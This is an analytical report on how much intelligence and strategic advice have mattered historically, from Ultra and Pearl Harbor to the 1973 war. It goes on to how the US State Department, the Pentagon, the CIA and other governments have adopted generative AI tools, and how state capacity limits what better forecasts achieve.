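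The military historian John Keegan was more sceptical of intelligence in general. In his 2003 book *Intelligence in War*, he concluded that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts" (quoted in Warner's review of the book). In a milder passage quoted by the Hoover Institution, he called intelligence "usually necessary but not a sufficient condition of victory". David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, similarly believed that the Allies would have won even if they had had the worst intelligence and the Germans the best, because the Allies had more people and industry, better government and more realistic leaders (cited in Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*).

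Hinsley also believed that the Allies would have won without Ultra, so he and Kahn disagreed mainly about how long it would have taken. Harold Deutsch, a historian who served in American wartime intelligence, leaned towards Hinsley. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, he considered victory in the spring of 1945 "unthinkable" without Ultra.

The balance of forces explains some of the disagreement, since good information seems to have mattered most when the two sides were fairly evenly matched. Hinsley thought Ultra was crucial in the summer of 1942, when Rommel was close to breaking through, but less important at the battle of Alamein that October, when the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as their enemy. At the other extreme, the codebreakers gave the defenders of Crete full details of the German attack in May 1941, and the defenders still lost the island,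 though they made the German victory very costly.

Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted Enigma messages, also mattered little until the British had learned to use it. The codebreakers read some Enigma traffic regularly from the spring of 1940 and produced many decrypts during the campaigns in Norway and France. According to Hinsley, commanders could not use them because Britain lacked the expertise and the procedures for sending them securely. Ultra began to contribute only a year later. Some information also arrived too late. For example, the codebreakers did not find the Enigma setting for one message of 26 October 1939 until 17 January 1940.

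Warner points out that Keegan dealt with intelligence for generals and admirals but left out intelligence for national leaders, who decide whether to fight a war and what it is for. This gap in Keegan's argument matters for strategic advice.

### Reading instructions at the negotiating table

Peacetime diplomacy comes closer to the work of a strategic advisor. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated limits on their fleets. Japan asked for 70 per cent of American strength in battleships and aircraft carriers. An American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 of the delegations' messages, according to the U.S. Army, and learned the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. American negotiators held out until Japan agreed to 60 per cent, a ratio of 5-5-3 between the United States, Britain and Japan.

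The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000. A limit of 70 per cent of the American total would have given Japan 367,500 tons. The difference equalled one and a half battleships of the largest size permitted, and naval officers on both sides thought it might decide a war between the two countries.

The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, credits Yardley's bureau with enabling the United States to out-negotiate Japan. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, is less sure. He notes that Britain and the United States both wanted the 5-5-3 ratio and had strong bargaining positions, and that the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would give way without reading Japanese telegrams. Japan also had its own reasons to settle. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington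 Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would limit the American fleet too.

The United States did not keep its advantage. It built few warships in the following years, and Ferris puts the real balance between Britain, the United States and Japan at almost 5-4-3. By that rough measure, Japan had about three-quarters of American strength, more than it had asked for in Washington.

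Britain had a larger intelligence advantage at the London Naval Conference of 1930, where its codebreakers read the messages of all the other delegations. For several weeks British officials understood the split between Japan's diplomats and its naval officers better than either group did. The main British negotiator, Robert Craigie, used the decrypts to work out which compromises each side would accept. He then quietly suggested one of these to the Japanese as a fallback, under which the United States would have 18 heavy cruisers instead of the 21 it wanted and would delay starting work on three of them. Japan would stay close to the 70 per cent ratio it wanted while the treaty lasted, and Britain would face fewer American cruisers.

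Ferris thinks Craigie might have reached the same result without the decrypts, but with much more difficulty. The American delegation had no codebreakers because its government had closed Yardley's bureau a few months earlier. The delegation seems to have lost little, since British and Japanese diplomats told it most of what it needed to know. The British decrypts also showed that Japan was very worried about its finances. Britain could barely use this information, because open pressure might have offended Japan and disrupted its return to the gold standard, which the British and American treasuries wanted.

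The United States later read other governments' messages on a much larger scale. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and had it sell machines whose messages the two agencies could read. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had designed the machine whose decrypted messages revealed the routes of Rommel's supply ships. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's products. The West Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in 2020.

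American officials used such messages to help Britain against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982. But the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation was much more useful against smaller states than against America's main rivals.

### Magic and Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its most secure diplomatic messages, which they called Magic once decoded. On 6 December, Tokyo told its embassy in Washington to expect a long reply to the latest American proposals. NSA's *Information from Documentary Evidence on Messages No. 901, 902, 907, 910* shows that a US Navy station intercepted this message within half an hour, and that the army decoded and translated it the same day. The last part of the reply arrived the next morning and broke off the talks. A separate message told the ambassador to deliver the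 reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii and less than half an hour before the attack began. The head of the US Army sent a final warning to Hawaii by commercial telegraph, but it reached the army's headquarters there only after the bombing.

Magic contained no clear warning about Pearl Harbor, because Japan's navy had kept its plan out of diplomatic messages. In some other surprise attacks, leaders received a clear warning and disbelieved it. The Americans had also divided up the work, so the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor worked on Japanese naval systems and decrypted no diplomatic traffic, according to *Section III. Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a later US Navy inquiry. Japan was reading secret American diplomatic telegrams too, so the advantage was not entirely one-sided.

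Six months later, the US Navy could read enough of Japan's naval code to prepare an ambush. Elder (2006) describes in *Intelligence in War* how American codebreakers learned that Japan was about to attack a place it called AF, which they suspected was Midway, an island in the Pacific. To check, they had the base there send an unencrypted report that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz placed three aircraft carriers north of the island. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own.

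Keegan pointed out that luck and individual decisions could easily have turned Midway into an American defeat. Elder replies that without the intelligence, Nimitz would never have had the chance to win. Both can be right, because the decrypts improved the odds without settling the result. Elder supports his wider claim that intelligence can be decisive with five victories he chose for that purpose, so his evidence shows that intelligence is sometimes decisive but not how often.

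### From codebreaking to advice

In the Atlantic, the right response to a decrypt was usually obvious, which was to keep merchant ships away from U-boats. Oehlen found that decrypted messages without positions had no lasting effect on sinkings or survival. A strategic advisor would be more useful when the right response was not obvious. In London in 1930, it might have found a way to use Japan's financial worries without causing offence. Before Pearl Harbor, it might have recommended inexpensive precautions at every American base in the Pacific, which would not have required knowing where Japan would strike. Oehlen's 40 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what good recommendations are worth.

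The Atlantic was also unusual because the Allies made the same kind of decision thousands of times. A government signs few treaties and fights few wars. An advisor that slightly improved those decisions might be valuable, but showing its effect as clearly as Oehlen could would take many years.

Allied codebreakers relied on German weather stations beginning their reports with the same words, on operators reusing settings, and on code books the British captured from German vessels. Germany could also cut off the intelligence without knowing the Allies had it. After it changed its U-boats' Enigma machines in February 1942, the Allies could not read U-boat messages for about ten months.

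An advisor that works from public information does not depend on such mistakes. Sudria could plant false signals or make its decisions harder to predict, but changing its ciphers would not disable Norland's advisor. Acquiring a comparable advisor would do more to reduce Norland's advantage. Even then, Norland would still benefit from avoiding its own errors, and would lose mainly what it gained by exploiting Sudria's. The difference from codebreaking is smaller if the advisor's best information comes from intercepted messages, because a change of cipher would then make its advice worse.

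Norland would have less need to keep its advisor secret than the Allies had to protect Ultra. If the Germans had discovered Ultra, they could have cut off the decrypts within weeks, whereas Sudria might need years to develop an equally good advisor. But if Norland's offers kept matching Sudria's limits exactly, Sudria would have a reason to develop one faster. Oehlen's game suggests that Norland should then sometimes settle for less than it could get, especially early on, when it has the most future gains to protect. It could use the advice more freely where results depend heavily on luck, because Sudria would find it harder to notice a pattern.

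Britain struggled at first to put Ultra to use, and a state with a superhuman AI advisor would probably have similar trouble. Britain's codebreaking staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to 7,000 by early 1944, and many of them worked on getting the results to the people who needed them. A government with such an advisor would need fewer analysts, but it would still have to get secret information to the advisor and usable advice to ministers in time.

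## How intelligence and foreign-policy agencies have adopted generative AI since 2023

By late 2026 the US State Department and the Pentagon had given most of their staff access to generative AI. Officials use it mainly to search, translate and draft. Intelligence agencies also use it for analysis and warning, but they publish much less about the results. There is very little public evidence of any agency using AI to recommend what a government should do.

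Suppose an official in Norland's trade ministry has a chatbot. She could ask it to translate and summarise Sudria's budget, to estimate from the budget how willing Sudria is to cut its tariff, or to advise whether Norland should sign a trade deal. A colleague who reads Sudrian can check the translation in minutes, but the ministry might never find out whether the advice was right.

### The first chatbots

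GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders*, from January 2025, describes a chatbot that the CIA had reportedly spent two years developing. It lets analysts talk to simulated presidents and prime ministers, which makes it a tool for analysis rather than drafting. One way to test it would be to compare the simulated leaders' answers with what the real leaders later did.

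By the spring of 2024, thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were also using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public and commercially available information and answers questions about it. The CIA had long used older kinds of machine learning. Its chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, was enthusiastic but wary about generative AI, which he compared to a "crazy, drunk friend" (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*).

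### StateChat

The best-documented system is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. Diplomats send formal reports, called cables, between embassies and Washington, and the department's staff produced an average of 6,300 of them a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund, which pays for new technology in federal agencies, invested $18.2 million in StateChat, starting in May 2024.

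According to the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), the first version allowed each user only one conversation, deleted it after 24 hours, and took hours to process an uploaded document. About 150 people tested it for several weeks and quickly showed that they needed better document uploads and a connection to the department's own data. The department then admitted volunteers in stages.

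| Stage | StateChat users |
|---|---|
| First (alpha) test, 2024 | 150 |
| End of the five-month beta test | 8,000 |
| Start of full operation | 12,000 |
| Three months later | 23,000 |
| June 2025 | about 40,000 |
| June 2026 | more than 62,000 |

The department has about 80,000 staff, so roughly three-quarters of them had used StateChat by June 2026. The fund also mentions "98% adoption", but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains that this is the share of diplomatic posts where somebody uses the tool.

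StateChat is approved for sensitive but not classified information, and getting even that approval took about a year of security work. The State Department says the tool would have been far less useful without the approval, because it could not have drawn on cables and internal reports.

US State Department staff use StateChat for tasks such as drafting emails and analysing cables, according to CDO Magazine. It can also answer questions about the department's rulebook. In June 2025 the department decided to use it to help choose members of the panels that decide on diplomats' promotions, Reuters reported in *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). A spokesperson said that AI would not carry out the evaluations.

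### What the time savings are worth

The State Department surveyed StateChat's users in August and September 2025. Smith (2026) summarises the results in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. About 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. Ninety per cent of regular users said the tool saved them time, an average of 1.6 hours a week for each task they used it for, and 96 per cent would recommend it.

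The survey's respondents were at most about 7 per cent of users, and they chose to take part. People who like a tool are more likely to fill in a survey about it, and the department warned that "statistical inference is not appropriate". Regular users who had saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the work of checking them, and poor connections to the other systems they used.

The Technology Modernization Fund puts the saving at two hours a week per user, which is at least plausible. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which AI users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their time, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Those savings are also self-reported.

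The fund's totals are harder to reconcile. It says the tool's top uses save 20,000 hours a week, or about 1 million a year, yet it projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for 2026. If all 62,000 users saved two hours a week, the total would be more than 6 million hours a year. Less common uses might explain some of the difference, and many registered users may rarely open the tool.

Even so, StateChat has probably been worth its cost. The fund values 2 million hours at $94 million, or $47 an hour. At that rate, the $18.2 million investment equals the value of about 387,000 hours, so it would pay for itself once each user had saved a little over six hours in total. Running costs and the department's own spending would raise that figure, but StateChat could still pay for itself even if the survey greatly overstated the time saved.

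Hours saved do not measure whether the work got better. The department has measured quality at least once, in an earlier AI project that digitised and translated more than 115,000 documents and extracted data from them. It reports that the project saved 76,500 hours and improved the accuracy of financial data by 28 per cent. Somebody could check those entries against the original documents, but there is no equivalent way to check a cable about whether a coalition government will survive.

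### An older model

In March 2026 StateChat switched to an older AI model because President Trump had directed all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to ease its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), based on an internal document, reported that the State Department had replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, and a source told the outlet that Claude's had run to June 2025. The change left StateChat with training data that ended 13 months earlier, before the American presidential election of November 2024, so it could not have named the winner unless someone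 supplied that information.

Old training data matters little when a diplomat pastes in a cable and asks for a summary, because the cable supplies the facts. It matters much more when someone asks how a foreign government is likely to react to a new sanction, because the model's answer might be based on a government that has since left office. The switch therefore did the most harm to uses closest to strategic advice.

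None of the published figures would show this. The department's survey closed on 26 September 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its results cover neither model. The department's published user count for June 2026, three months after the switch, was its highest yet.

The State Department's choice of words may also mislead outsiders. After President Trump changed his terminology, the department told staff in an internal cable to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The department renamed the technology without making any claim about what StateChat can do.

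### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon moved faster and on a larger scale. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, with Google's Gemini. The site grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in its first six months, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. She describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but other outlets just call them users. The count was almost 1.7 million by early July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

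On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to its GenAI.mil site. About 3 million military and civilian workers can use them (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A senior official said in September that more than 2 million people had used the site in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If both figures are right, that was about two-thirds of everyone with access. The site has about half a million "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*), which suggests that perhaps a quarter of the weekly users rely on it heavily.

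A high user count can include many people who rarely use the tool. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, found that about 35 per cent of its employees had tried its own chatbot in the first five weeks, but the median user had sent only six prompts. The median number of prompts per user on GenAI.mil would be better evidence of its importance than another million users.

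Much of the work appears to be routine. Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write the reports that Congress requires, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes how a Pentagon task force is also using it to streamline work in army units such as the 82nd Airborne Division.

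*Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) gives a less enthusiastic account of AI use among the Pentagon's staff officers. If a revolution in automating office work is coming, Canter writes, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon". This is compatible with the user figures, because 2 million people can each save an hour on emails without changing how a plan reaches the secretary of defence.

The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT has security limits similar to StateChat's. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the Pentagon has cleared it for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. An officer can use it to rewrite a training schedule but not to examine a war plan.

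### The CIA and the NSA

Intelligence agencies work mostly with secrets, so they have to run AI on classified networks and rarely discuss the results. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave an unusually detailed account of the agency's plans for AI, reported in GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

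Over the next few years, the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to sort incoming material, point out trends, edit drafts and check those drafts against the agency's professional standards. Ellis expects officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

Ellis promised that AI would not "do the thinking for our analysts", but he also said it would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions at the top of an intelligence report and often the only part a busy minister reads. Drafting them is much closer to analysis than checking grammar is, because an analyst who starts from a machine's draft may change the wording but keep the conclusion.

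In June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, announced a reorganisation of the agency (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). The CIA turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure, and moved offensive hacking to a separate cyber centre. The new directorate is putting the agency's data into standard formats, which should help AI search it.

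The most important change may be in how the CIA buys technology. Ratcliffe said that a purchase used to take as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the whole process often took three years or more. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in its first six months under the new rules. This shortens fielding time, which is the time between when a model first exists and when a government's decision-makers routinely use it.

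Ratcliffe credited technology with helping the CIA find an American airman shot down over Iran, but he did not say what part, if any, AI had played. He also said that only people can decide which path to follow.

The NSA has used older forms of AI for decades. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in 2026 that the agency wanted access to all the leading models. In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, he says the aim is to help analysts do better work, not to replace them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to greatly speed up jobs that now take days or weeks.

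Those are statements of intent. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group critical of the agency's surveillance, says the agency is known to use AI to gather information on foreign governments, process languages, find threats on computer networks and monitor its own analysts. The group adds that little else is public.

### Doubts inside the agencies

Some of the best evidence about AI in intelligence analysis comes from *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal, whose contributors express their own views rather than the agency's. They disagree about whether the greater danger is adopting AI too slowly or trusting it too much.

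In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in September 2026, former senior CIA analyst William Schlickenmaier warns that without radical change, the US intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

In the same month, Justin Edmondson of the Office of Naval Intelligence argued in *Judgment Under Tempo* that the tools already in use may be weakening analysts' judgement. He says systems that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, an agency could record large time savings for years while its analysis slowly got worse.

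*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), from the June issue, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. The models also produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, which is a particular problem in intelligence because the evidence is often too thin to expose a bad hypothesis quickly.

A third September article, *AI and Expertise*, written under the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as a kind of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they have an intelligence service gather and interpret the information for them. On this definition, an analyst who relies on AI delegates the job a second time, and the minister who receives the report may not know it.

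### NATO and other governments

NATO bought a version of Maven, a military AI system made by the American company Palantir, in March 2025 and declared it fully operational in August 2026. Maven began as a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone video. NATO's version combines intelligence from many sources for the command that runs the alliance's operations. It also helps staff find targets and plan, so it comes closer to giving advice than an office chatbot does. "Fully operational" means that the system is ready for use, not that it improves commanders' decisions.

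In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's foreign ministry was using an early AI system, built at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to assess the risks of foreign investment projects. In a 2024 paper, researchers from institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They built it on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had published for anyone to download. The paper shows that a rival can build such a tool from an American company's work, though not that any Chinese commander uses it.

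In March 2025 the *Guardian* and the Israeli outlets *+972* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was training its own language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications, so that officers could ask questions about particular people. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. A rival could copy StateChat by buying the same commercial model, but would need the intercepts to copy Unit 8200's tool.

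France's armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral. This gives it some protection against the kind of disruption StateChat suffered, at least if the US government is the cause.

Britain has produced one of the few independent checks on claims that AI saves time. Its Department for Business and Trade, which negotiates the country's trade agreements, tested Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, with 1,000 licences in late 2024. Staff were satisfied with it and wrote some emails and summaries faster, but the department's evaluators found no robust evidence that productivity had risen. Staff using Copilot did some data analysis more slowly and less accurately.

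The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI an official advisory role. In June 2025 it announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, to analyse decisions and give technical advice. The announcement does not establish whether ministers consider the system's advice or whether that advice is worth considering.

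### Evidence on advice

The other documented cases only come close to policy advice. StateChat helped choose people for promotion panels, which is a personnel matter. The CIA's simulated leaders can help an analyst guess how a foreign president would react to a proposal, but someone else has to decide whether to make the proposal. The US Army War College's wargame with an AI advisor was an exercise, as are the wargames in a 2025 article on human-AI cooperation in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (Vol. 69, No. 4).

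One reason is that American intelligence agencies are supposed to inform policy without recommending it. An essay in the same issue, *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), proposes a much more ambitious role, in which teams of people and AI would collect, analyse and deliver intelligence simultaneously and help to devise strategies. Russo objects in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* (2026) that this would blur the line between analysis and advocacy. The concern is reasonable, since an agency that has recommended a policy has a motive to find evidence that the policy is working. But if agencies keep to the rule, a superhuman strategic advisor would have to work elsewhere, perhaps in the president's or prime minister's office.

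Secrecy is another reason for the shortage of public evidence. The chatbots with published user figures cannot read classified material, which many decisions about war and diplomacy depend on. A government that did use AI to advise its leaders on these decisions would have good reasons not to announce it, as the Allies had with Ultra. The shortage is therefore only weak evidence that no government is using AI this way.

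Agencies could learn more from how they introduce these tools. StateChat grew in stages from 150 users to 8,000, but the State Department admitted volunteers, so comparing them with their colleagues would partly measure enthusiasm. If the department had chosen among the volunteers by lottery, it could have compared the work of those admitted with the work of those not yet admitted. Experienced diplomats could have graded cables without knowing who had used the chatbot, and the department could have scored both groups' forecasts about the countries they covered. It could still do this when it introduces AI agents, the next step in its playbook.

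Ministers may already be receiving some AI advice that is recorded only as drafting help. Suppose the official in Norland's trade ministry asks her chatbot to draft a memo on the tariff talks. The draft sets out three options. The first is to wait until September, and it gets the most persuasive paragraph. She corrects two figures and sends the memo on, and the minister decides to wait. The ministry's statistics would record one document drafted and perhaps two hours saved.

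## How state capacity limits what good advice can achieve

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through its officials, forces, budgets and institutions. It limits what even a superhuman strategic advisor could achieve. Leaders may ignore good advice, and even if they accept it, the state may be unable to carry it out.

### Warnings that leaders did not believe

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 surprised Joseph Stalin, although by one count he had received 87 separate, credible warnings. Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, explains that Stalin was convinced Hitler would not attack before dealing with Britain. German deception encouraged this belief. It included two letters, if they are genuine, in which Hitler gave Stalin his word that he would not invade. Stalin dismissed warnings to the contrary as disinformation or provocation.

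Telling Stalin the truth was dangerous. Ivan Proskurov, who ran Soviet military intelligence until 1940, insisted on doing so, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views and prospered.

A more accurate forecast would probably have changed nothing, because Stalin distrusted the people who brought the warnings and would have seen a more confident warning as a bolder trick. If he had believed one, the Soviet Union could easily have taken some useful precautions, such as dispersing the aircraft that Germany destroyed on the ground. But Stalin's purges had removed much of the army's leadership, and it was short of equipment and supplies. The army could not have fixed these problems in a few weeks, even with a warning.

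Hitler had poor information too. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander Carl Gustaf Mannerheim that he had not known the Soviet Union had 35,000 tanks, but would have invaded even if he had.

Four months after the invasion, Stalin did act on intelligence when he accepted reports that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia and moved large forces west to defend Moscow. Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Roundtable 10-15*, discuss a book by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that attributes the change to learning. Dahl is not convinced, because the main evidence that Stalin had learned is that he listened the second time. The reports about Japan were also good news, which may have made them easier to believe.

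Israel's failure in October 1973 was different because its intelligence analysts were wrong as well. They believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. But in 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to force negotiations over the Sinai peninsula through a limited war, which he could fight with the weapons he had. King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel several weeks before the attack, as did a well-placed Egyptian spy the night before. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) quotes Bar-Joseph's view that the prime minister, Golda Meir, and other leaders had "ample warnings".

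A better forecast could have achieved more in 1973 than in 1941, because Israel's defence plan depended on warning of an attack. A small standing army would hold the borders while the reserves mobilised, and Israeli leaders counted on at least 48 hours' notice. An advisor that recognised Sadat's change of strategy could have given them weeks of notice.

With more warning, Israel's leaders might still have done too little. The Jerusalem Post reports that when the defence minister asked for reinforcements on the Golan Heights, the chief of staff, David Elazar, sent two tank companies. He told aides that 100 Israeli tanks against 800 Syrian ones "ought to be enough". According to *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws*, for a decade most experts blamed Israel's early defeats on the lack of warning, but many later blamed poor preparation for war. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020)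 takes the second view and holds the generals and politicians as responsible as the intelligence service.

Six days into the war, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, warned that Egypt was about to launch a new offensive. Israel's reserves were already in the field, so the army was able to prepare at once, and it regained the initiative.

In 2022 the United States had a correct forecast and believed it, but some of its allies were doubtful. From late 2021 it told them that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and it published some of its evidence. Britain agreed, but the French and German governments remained doubtful until shortly before the invasion on 24 February. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv that morning and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had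 expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. They were right about the cost, but Russia invaded anyway. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which had turned out to be false, also made allies less willing to trust American warnings.

A more accurate forecast of the invasion would have added little, since American officials were already almost certain it would happen. They could not stop it, because the United States had ruled out sending troops and the threat of sanctions did not deter Russia. If the allies had believed the warning, they could have prepared sanctions and sent weapons earlier, but they could not have replaced Russian gas in three months. The American forecast of how the war would go was much less accurate. Officials feared that Kyiv would fall within days, and a better estimate of Ukraine's resistance might have persuaded them to send heavier weapons before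 the war.

An AI advisor would have one advantage over Proskurov because it has no career or life to protect. But an official like Golikov could rewrite its reports before they reached the leader, and a dictator could order his engineers to retrain it until it agreed with him. A long record of scored forecasts might help persuade doubtful allies, provided the state that owned the advisor shared the record with them.

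### When action averts only half the loss

The cost of weak execution is easier to calculate. In Norland's fuel plan, spending $10 billion on tankers and storage would prevent all of the $100 billion loss if the strait closed. Suppose instead that Norland's ports are too slow to unload all the tankers, so the same spending prevents only half the loss.

With the forecaster who catches 80 per cent of closures and gives false alarms in 10 per cent of other years, Norland still spends an average of $1.56 billion a year on protection and loses $1.6 billion from closures that came without a warning. It now also loses $3.2 billion from closures it prepared for. The total is $6.36 billion, compared with $8 billion without a forecaster, so the forecaster saves $1.64 billion instead of $4.84 billion. The table shows the savings in billions of dollars for other forecasters.

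| Forecaster | Savings if action averts half the loss | Savings if action averts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 1.64 | 4.84 |
| 90% hits, 5% false alarms | 2.42 | 6.02 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 7.20 |

Norland starts with savings of $1.64 billion. The better forecaster adds $0.78 billion and a perfect one would add $1.56 billion, while fixing the ports adds $3.2 billion. Norland would therefore save less with perfect forecasts and slow ports than with the 80 per cent forecaster and good ports.

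The reason is that the effectiveness of action multiplies the benefit of every correct warning. If protection averts a share e of the loss, a forecaster saves Norland:

e × L × pH − C × [pH + (1 − p)F]

For the 80 per cent forecaster, this comes to 6.4e − 1.56, in billions of dollars. If e is below about 24 per cent, the result is negative and Norland should ignore the warnings, because responding costs more than it saves. For the 90 per cent forecaster, the formula gives 7.2e − 1.18. The difference between the two forecasters grows with e, from $0.78 billion when action is half effective to $1.18 billion when it is fully effective, so a more capable state gains more from the same improvement in advice.

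Disbelief reduces the value similarly. If Norland's cabinet acts on half the warnings and chooses them no better than chance, every figure in the table halves. With slow ports and a doubtful cabinet, the 80 per cent forecaster saves $0.82 billion. Replacing it with the 90 per cent forecaster would add $0.39 billion, persuading the cabinet to heed every warning $0.82 billion, and fixing the ports $1.6 billion.

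These figures leave out the cost of each improvement. If widening the ports cost $20 billion, Norland would need more than six years to recover the money at $3.2 billion a year, whereas better AI forecasts might cost only a few million. A finance minister could sensibly buy the forecasts first, even though the ports matter more. The order of importance also depends on where a state starts, since one with excellent ports and no forecaster would gain most from the forecaster.

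### From technology to national power

Several scholars have argued that a state gains more from using a technology well than from having it first. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and major organisational change. Britain pioneered them, but only the United States and Japan built their fleets around them in the Second World War, and few countries have operated them since. Suicide bombing costs very little, but established armed groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, partly, Horowitz argues, because they already had settled ways of operating.

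If this theory is right, organisational change should be the main obstacle to using an AI advisor, because access to a model costs much less than a warship. Consistent with this, the US intelligence agencies neglected their own prediction market, which Horowitz helped to study.

Many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI, including Richard Danzig, also considered adoption the decisive factor. Another expert said of leaders' understanding of AI, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Pruet and colleagues suggest that institutions may be using AI the way early factories used electricity, which owners first installed as a direct replacement for their central source of mechanical power.

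Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He finds that national power has depended more on spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through many industries than on inventing them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more engineers who could introduce new machinery across the economy, and it became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s Japan dominated parts of the electronics industry, but the United States spread computing more widely.

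Ding's evidence suggests that a state whose ministries, ports and factories all used a good AI advisor could overtake a state where only the president had a superhuman one. But his cases concern economic growth over decades. A president can use an advisor in a single crisis without waiting for the technology to spread more widely.

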